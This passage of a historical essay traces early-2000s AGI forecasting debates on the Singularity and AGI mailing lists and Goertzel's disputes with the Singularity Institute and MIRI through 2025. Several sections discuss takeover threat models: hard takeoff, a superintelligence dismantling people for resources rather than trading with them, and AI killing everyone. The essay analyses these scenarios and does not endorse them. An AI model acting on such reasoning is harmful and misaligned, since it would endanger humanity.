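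Grimes believed that somebody already had a general intelligence algorithm. His evidence was a news report of a system that retrieves similar pictures, which he thought performed exactly as one would expect such an algorithm to. Mahoney had asked whether clicking on a picture of a dog running across a lawn would bring up other dogs, or just brown objects on green backgrounds. The story of the army's tank-spotting network has the same ambiguity. Grimes conceded that the report didn't settle the question, but asked whether it really mattered. It mattered a lot, because a program that only matches colours is no evidence of a general algorithm.

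A member who signed himself Tom disputed the biology. He argued that brains everywhere develop the same visual cortex, mostly in the womb, so the instructions for it must be in the genes. He added that all mammals have an amygdala and a hypothalamus, but only humans have music, storytelling and science, so those two structures can't account for everything people inherit. Tom also doubted that pattern matching was enough, because inventing a concept is much harder than recognising one. Everyone can recognise a butterfly, but he doubted that anyone on the list would have thought of one if butterflies had never existed.

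His best objection also applies to Mahoney's estimate. He wrote that scientists already had all the genetic information needed to build a human but still did not understand much of it. Knowing a limit on the length of the instructions therefore does little to help scientists understand them.

The dispute over the cortex was a real scientific one that outlasted the thread. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a later essay on LessWrong, presents it as mainly a question of how much of the mind's software comes from the genome and how much from general learning during life. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) still included the idea of a single cortical algorithm in their *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*. Another writer on the AGI list pointed out that evolution had far more computing power than one brain has in a lifetime, so we should expect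 some solutions to hard problems to be innate. Even if Grimes was right about the cortex, that gave him no reason to expect the algorithm by 2009.

Mahoney raised a more technical difficulty about how much memory a learner needs. Tom had complained that Grimes expected a pattern matcher to fill up, after which new experience would mostly repeat the old. Mahoney's research on language suggested that the memory required grows roughly as *N*/log *N*, where *N* is the amount of training data. By that formula, going from a million items to a billion takes about 670 times as much memory, so the learner never comes close to filling up. Grimes replied that words were a poor guide, because raw sensory input is much more repetitive and the brain strips out the repetition at once.

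Grimes wanted a crash programme, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. He thought most of the parts already existed and only needed assembling. He estimated that hardware to process each of the senses would cost at most $8,000, and that a modest laboratory with cameras, manipulators and mobile robots would cost not much more than $50,000. He was in a hurry because he expected companies to build AI anyway. They would treat the source code as a trade secret, governments would then make it a state secret, and independent researchers would lose the profits and any say in what followed.

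### Goertzel's ten years

Goertzel also thought the date depended on effort, and put it at ten years "if we really, really try". Such a forecast is hard to test unless the forecaster states beforehand how many people and how much money he means. Otherwise, if ten years pass without an AGI, he can say that people did not try hard enough.

Goertzel was more careful in a 2007 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which Proulx (2007) summarised. It replied to both Kurzweil and the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had criticised Kurzweil's book. McDermott objected that Kurzweil had not proved that a Singularity was near, that scanning a brain into a computer would not make anyone understand intelligence, and that machines could not improve without limit. Goertzel thought Kurzweil was too sure of himself and wanted his dates to come with confidence intervals. He preferred to lay out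 a range of scenarios, including steady progress, dead ends and several kinds of Singularity, one of which was the "AI Big Brother" of his 2004 essay. He concluded that AGI would be difficult but might be achievable "within our lifetimes", a much looser forecast than ten years.

Kurzweil's route to AGI was to scan human brains and study the copies. Goertzel proposed raising AIs in virtual worlds instead. Talking parrots in the online world Second Life, for example, could learn language from thousands of human players, with built-in rewards for using it correctly. McDermott's point about brain scans does not apply to this plan, which does not use them. Grimes accepted that virtual bodies are attractive because each additional one is almost free. But he thought building the virtual world had turned out to be a huge job, enough to double or triple the cost of the whole project, so he preferred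 cheap robots.

Several people in Goertzel's circle tied an early date to their own methods. Loosemore told the economist Robin Hanson on the AGI list that human-level AGI might arrive in the coming decade if people saw the problems of AI as he did. Otherwise he agreed with the sceptics, and expected nothing from conventional AI for a long time, if ever. The AGI developer Peter Voss said in 2007 that human-level AGI would take less than ten years and probably less than five. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Voss reasoned that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. People who believe they have found a shortcut will expect AGI soon, so these forecasts are not independent evidence that it was close.

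Goertzel later helped survey a wider group. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) found that most of the experts surveyed expected human-level AI within the coming decades, though they disagreed strongly about when and in what order the milestones would come. They also doubted that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Their doubts challenged the view that the date depended mainly on effort.

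### What happened

The near-term predictions all failed. Clemmensen had given 2006, Grimes 2009 and 2012, and Voss and Goertzel had allowed ten years. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI in 2029, which has not arrived yet. AI Impacts traces that forecast mostly to his extrapolation of computer hardware.

Kassan's pessimism also proved wrong. He gave two sentences in which a committee denies a group a parade permit, one saying "they" advocated violence and the other that "they" feared it. He argued that working out who "they" are may take unlimited knowledge of the world, and that a program would need a store of facts about committees and marches. Language models now routinely handle such sentences, although nobody typed in those facts. By 2026 the best of them also write working software and prove new mathematical theorems.

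They do it in the way that Kassan mentioned and set aside, with a fairly simple program and enormously complex data. The code that defines and trains a basic language model takes a few hundred to a few thousand lines, not counting the standard software libraries it uses. That is close to Mahoney's guess of 10⁶ bits, though the resemblance isn't evidence about the brain. The rest of the model is numbers that the network learns, and developers enlarge their networks roughly in proportion to the training data, much as Mahoney's formula would suggest. The same general kind of network also handles text, speech and images, which partly supports Grimes's belief in a single method of learning.

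Mahoney's other estimates were less accurate. In 2007 he wrote that if Turing and Landauer were right, an ordinary PC was already powerful enough to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. He thought it lacked only training data, which could come only from "the experience of growing up in a human body". A small language model with eight billion learned numbers, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits and runs on a good home computer, so he was not wildly wrong about running such a program. Training the leading models, however, takes many thousands of specialised chips. He was wrong that the data required a human body, since it came mostly from text that people had already written. Goertzel's parrots were meant to learn from crowds of people in a virtual world. Language models also learn from crowds of people, in a sense, but they did not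 need the virtual world.

Money mattered more than the experts surveyed by Baum and colleagues expected. Much of the progress came after companies spent vast sums on one approach, large neural networks. This supports Goertzel's view that effort affects the date, although the effort went into a design that was not his. Grimes was partly right about secrecy. The leading companies keep their best models to themselves, but others publish models that anyone can download.

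Kassan's remarks on testing have held up better than his forecast. He observed that nobody can test a neural network on every possible input, and that programmers cannot fix a faulty one the way they fix ordinary software, because nobody can trace the connections that produce its behaviour. Researchers can now trace some of them, but developers still test only a sample of inputs and mostly correct faults by further training.

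Expert forecasts have moved earlier. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave 2059 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. A year later, 1,714 researchers gave 2047. The same researchers gave 2116 for automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, so all these dates should be treated as rough. In May 2026, one aggregate of AGI forecasts had an 80% interval of 2027 to 2043.

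Goertzel's own date, by contrast, has moved later. In 2024, according to Futurism's *Matter of Time*, he said that human-level AGI was plausible within "the next three to eight years", or between 2027 and 2032. That is at least a decade later than he had once hoped, but it is now within the range that other forecasters consider likely.

None of this quite answers Fox, because human-level AI would not by itself be a Singularity. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad has since made the kind of argument Fox was looking for. A *Summary* of it lists five reasons to doubt that an AI's intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate. One is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

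Suppose, for example, that each round of self-improvement makes an AI work 1.5 times as fast, but the next improvement takes twice as much work. Each round then lasts a third longer than the one before, and progress slows down. If the next improvement takes only 1.2 times as much work, each round is a fifth shorter, and even an unlimited number of rounds would take no more than five times as long as the first. Progress up to 2026 does not show which case is closer to the truth, because people kept adding money, researchers and computers.

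## How the list faded and where its arguments went

The Singularity list has no known closing notice, and the date of its last message is uncertain. The latest evidence of activity is a short note on Goertzel's website, where he wrote that both his lists were "still rolling along". The subscription page had gone offline years earlier, along with the website that hosted it, and he had finally put up a new page. By then other people were helping him run the lists. John Rose co-moderated the AGI list, and Giulio Prisco and Amara Angelica of KurzweilAI, Ray Kurzweil's news site, moderated the Singularity list.

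The note is undated, but Goertzel probably wrote it in the first half of 2015. The site runs on WordPress, which numbers items in the order their author creates them. The note is number 654, and Goertzel's post about working conditions at Amazon, dated 16 August 2015, is number 672. The numbers rose by about four a month over the following year.

### The end of Listbox

The email company Fastmail bought Listbox, which hosted both lists. Jenkins, in *Fastmail acquires Pobox and Listbox*, wrote that the company planned no significant changes in the immediate future. Fastmail later decided to concentrate on a newer product, Topicbox. Its *Find Your Favorite Features for Group Email in Topicbox* gave 1 March 2019 as Listbox's closing date. Customers could move their groups to Topicbox, but those who had not yet done so had to contact the company. If nobody moved the Singularity list, it ended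 by that date, and it may have gone quiet well before.

The AGI list did move from Listbox to Topicbox. In February 2017 its members were still on Listbox, arguing about whether a program becomes conscious when its parts feed information back to one another. Bromer (2017) objected that even a theory with some substance might not be strong in practice. In October 2024 the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg was on Topicbox defending adaptive resonance theory, his account of how brains learn. Grossberg (2024) wrote that it avoids problems that can occur in deep learning.

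Goertzel attributed the general decline of mailing lists to the rapid growth of social networks. He still thought lists were useful because email outlasts individual social networks. But social networks cannot fully explain why the Singularity list faded, since the AGI list faced the same competition and had lost the same subscription page.

Another likely reason is that people could now argue about Friendly AI elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and in 2008 they debated takeoff there at length. The book of that debate has chapters called "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", both subjects of the Singularity list. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, where anyone could post an essay and readers could vote and comment on it. People who wanted to discuss how to build an AGI had fewer alternatives. This explanation is inferred from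 the timing and the subjects.

The archive outlived the host because the Mail Archive, a separate public service, had kept its own copies. These copies hide email addresses, and the copy of the message in which Wilson defended proof against Mahoney has lost its date. The footer still directs readers to Listbox to unsubscribe. Members usually quoted the message they were answering, so a text can survive in a reply even when the original is hard to find, as Grimes's forecast of a Singularity in 2009 does.

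The older Extropians archive has fared better. The LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable version, built by a programmer, with a three-dimensional map of the messages. The map uses embeddings, lists of numbers computed from each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The programmer enjoyed using it to look for predictions that had come true or failed. A commenter pointed out a gap of about a year and a half between the end of the first Extropians archive and the start of a second.

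### Goertzel at the Singularity Institute

Goertzel was for a time a senior member of the Singularity Institute, although he rejected its central idea. In 2008 the Institute and his company Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code. He took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The Institute's interest in the project shrank after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader, and Goertzel eventually gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

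Goertzel told this history in his October 2010 essay on the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. Shortly before, a post about his AGI work had drawn many commenters who hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

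The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause the end of the human race. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- An AGI with roughly human values would probably soon diverge into something with little or no respect for them.
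- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He agreed that the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises.

### Random minds and the value of empathy

Goertzel found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible", but he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would make a mind reluctant to crush others. He said he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

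A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010) was much more certain. He argued that beyond some level of intelligence a mind must have empathy, because without it the mind loses the gains from cooperating with others indefinitely. Another commenter asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. He said he had none, since he could not cooperate with one. His critics replied that a superintelligence might see humans the same way.

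Another participant relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 parts or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one part or do ten repairs. In the time each takes to do a repair, the AI could make one part and the person only a tenth of a part. If the AI gives the person half a part for each repair, both gain.

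The commenter Nesov pointed out the flaw in this. The principle shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but the AI can also take them apart. If it can use few resources to turn the person's energy and materials into another machine that does 100 repairs an hour, it gains more than it would by trading. People rarely have this option in human economies, so economists can usually leave it out. Another commenter added that a superintelligence might lose more by waiting for slow humans to answer than it would gain from the trade.

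The believer in empathy also had to explain psychopaths, who can prosper without it. He replied that they are not intelligent enough, and do not live long enough, to suffer the full consequences. That reply protects his theory but makes it untestable on any mind that existed then. His critics had the stronger argument, though they showed only that intelligence does not guarantee empathy. An AGI could still have empathy if its builders managed to build it in.

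### Drifting values and fast takeoffs

Goertzel denied that human values are fragile. They have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so he thought they would keep evolving together with AGI. This argument answers people who want today's values to last forever, but it is less effective against the fear that an AGI's values would leave people out altogether, because those changes all happened among humans, who have similar bodies and need one another.

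Hanson replied on his blog in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values unlike ours, whose behaviour we would dislike. He considered this acceptable, if not ideal, and compared it to the way our own values differ from those of our ancestors. He saw little point in trying to prevent it soon, because he thought an attempt at world government was the greater risk. Hanson therefore accepted much of the Institute's forecast about values but rejected its conclusion about what to do.

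Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. He expected progress up to that level to be somewhat gradual, which would give people time to experiment. Hanson doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, but he did expect the world economy to speed up suddenly and greatly, with machines doing most of the thinking. The difference matters for safety because a single project can in principle choose a safe design, but nobody chooses the design of a whole competitive economy.

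Developments since 2010 have favoured Goertzel's expectation of a gradual approach. AI has improved over years, in public view, and researchers have had many imperfect systems to study. But he thought the danger would come after human-level AGI, which has not arrived.

### Proof, possibility and delay

Goertzel had no firm estimate of how a hard takeoff would end if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the outcome depended on features of the AGI that only experiments could reveal. He doubted that a useful proof was possible, because a proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which scientists may revise, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might lead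 to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

Hanson thought a provably friendly design was unlikely to do much to constrain an AI in a sudden local takeoff. He doubted even more that a small team would produce one while working in secret for fear of helping reckless rivals. The LessWrong critique *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* identified the belief that could still justify trying. If a hard takeoff would follow the first AGI almost immediately, and only a mathematically designed AGI could stay Friendly through it, then even a plan with a low chance of success is better than the alternatives.

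Goertzel mainly complained that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He was right, but a risk can matter without being likely. If there is a 30% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 30% chance that a hard takeoff kills everyone, the overall risk of extinction is 9%. That is well short of "highly likely" but far more than most people would accept.

He answered that delaying AGI would also cause deaths. Advanced AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies, so he told those who would hold it back for speculative reasons that "you're killing my grandma". Whether this outweighs a 9% risk depends on how long the delay would be and how much it would reduce the risk, and he gave no figures for either. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, which a delay of some decades would not.

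He repeated his 2004 proposal to experiment on early AIs, now with artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers as examples. Once scientists had a solid theory, humanity would decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. But in the same essay he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, pausing was never a real option, even if the experiments revealed a danger.

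### The 2012 dialogue

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, took up the dispute with Goertzel by email. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a good deal of agreement. Muehlhauser listed the beliefs he thought they shared, including that AGI was likely this century, that it might wipe out humanity, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. He suspected that they disagreed at a more basic level, about how to reason.

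Muehlhauser's standard was what he called technical rationality, which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with research on how human thinking goes wrong. Goertzel used probability in his own AI designs but did not consider it uniquely correct. One of the usual justifications for probability theory is the physicist Richard Cox's set of axioms, which require every route to a conclusion to give the same estimate of its truth. Goertzel objected that only a mind with unlimited computing power could always meet this requirement. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that science works because it comes closer to that ideal than faith or tradition does.

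This is relevant to whether a proof could cover a real AGI that departs from the idealised mathematics. Even a small departure can break a guarantee, so treating the ideal as something to approximate does not settle the question.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about goals. Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which allows a very intelligent AI to want to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. But he felt this was a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. A commenter on Hanson's blog had made the same point using the example of a pocket calculator, whose ability to solve problems is separate from the problem someone gives it.

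Muehlhauser was right, given the definition they both started from. Goertzel would have had a stronger case if he had left out the cosmos and asked which goals are likely in the minds people actually build.

### Open development

Goertzel and Pitt asked something similar in their "Nine Ways" paper, also from 2012. They suggested, among other things, giving a young AGI rich ethical teaching suited to its stage of development, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also recommended developing AGI sooner rather than later. Goertzel later said the paper argued that open source was the best practical path to AI safety. Open source lets many people find faults, but it also gives the software to the "nasty people" who he had said in 2010 worried him more than hard takeoffs.

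When a group of technology investors founded OpenAI in December 2015 with a promised billion dollars, Goertzel was delighted. He thought its founders were right about openness, and he hoped they might one day fund OpenCog. OpenAI instead grew rich on deep learning and now keeps its most capable models private. In January 2016 Goertzel guessed that deep learning made up about 15% of human-like cognition, an estimate that now looks much too low. He found money elsewhere in December 2017, when his SingularityNET project, a decentralised marketplace for AI, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens. They sold out about a minute after the public sale opened.

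Goertzel remains skeptical of language models. He titled his post on OpenAI's 2024 model o1 "A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI", according to the newsletter directory Reletter.

### The quarrel in 2025

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic. In 2024 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow today's AIs by training them and so cannot choose what the AIs will end up wanting. They say a superintelligence made in anything like this way would kill everyone.

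They propose an international ban, with governments monitoring the large collections of chips that such an AI would need. In 2003 Hibbard attacked Yudkowsky for dismissing regulation, but Yudkowsky now calls for stronger government action than Hibbard did.

Goertzel answered the book that autumn in a newsletter post titled *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argued that a mind's values depend on how people build and teach it, so the range of all possible minds is a poor guide to the ones we will get. He still wanted open, decentralised development. Language models lend his argument some support, because they learn from human writing and pick up human concepts, including moral ones. They do not settle the dispute, because an AI can understand people without caring about them, which was also the objection to Loosemore.
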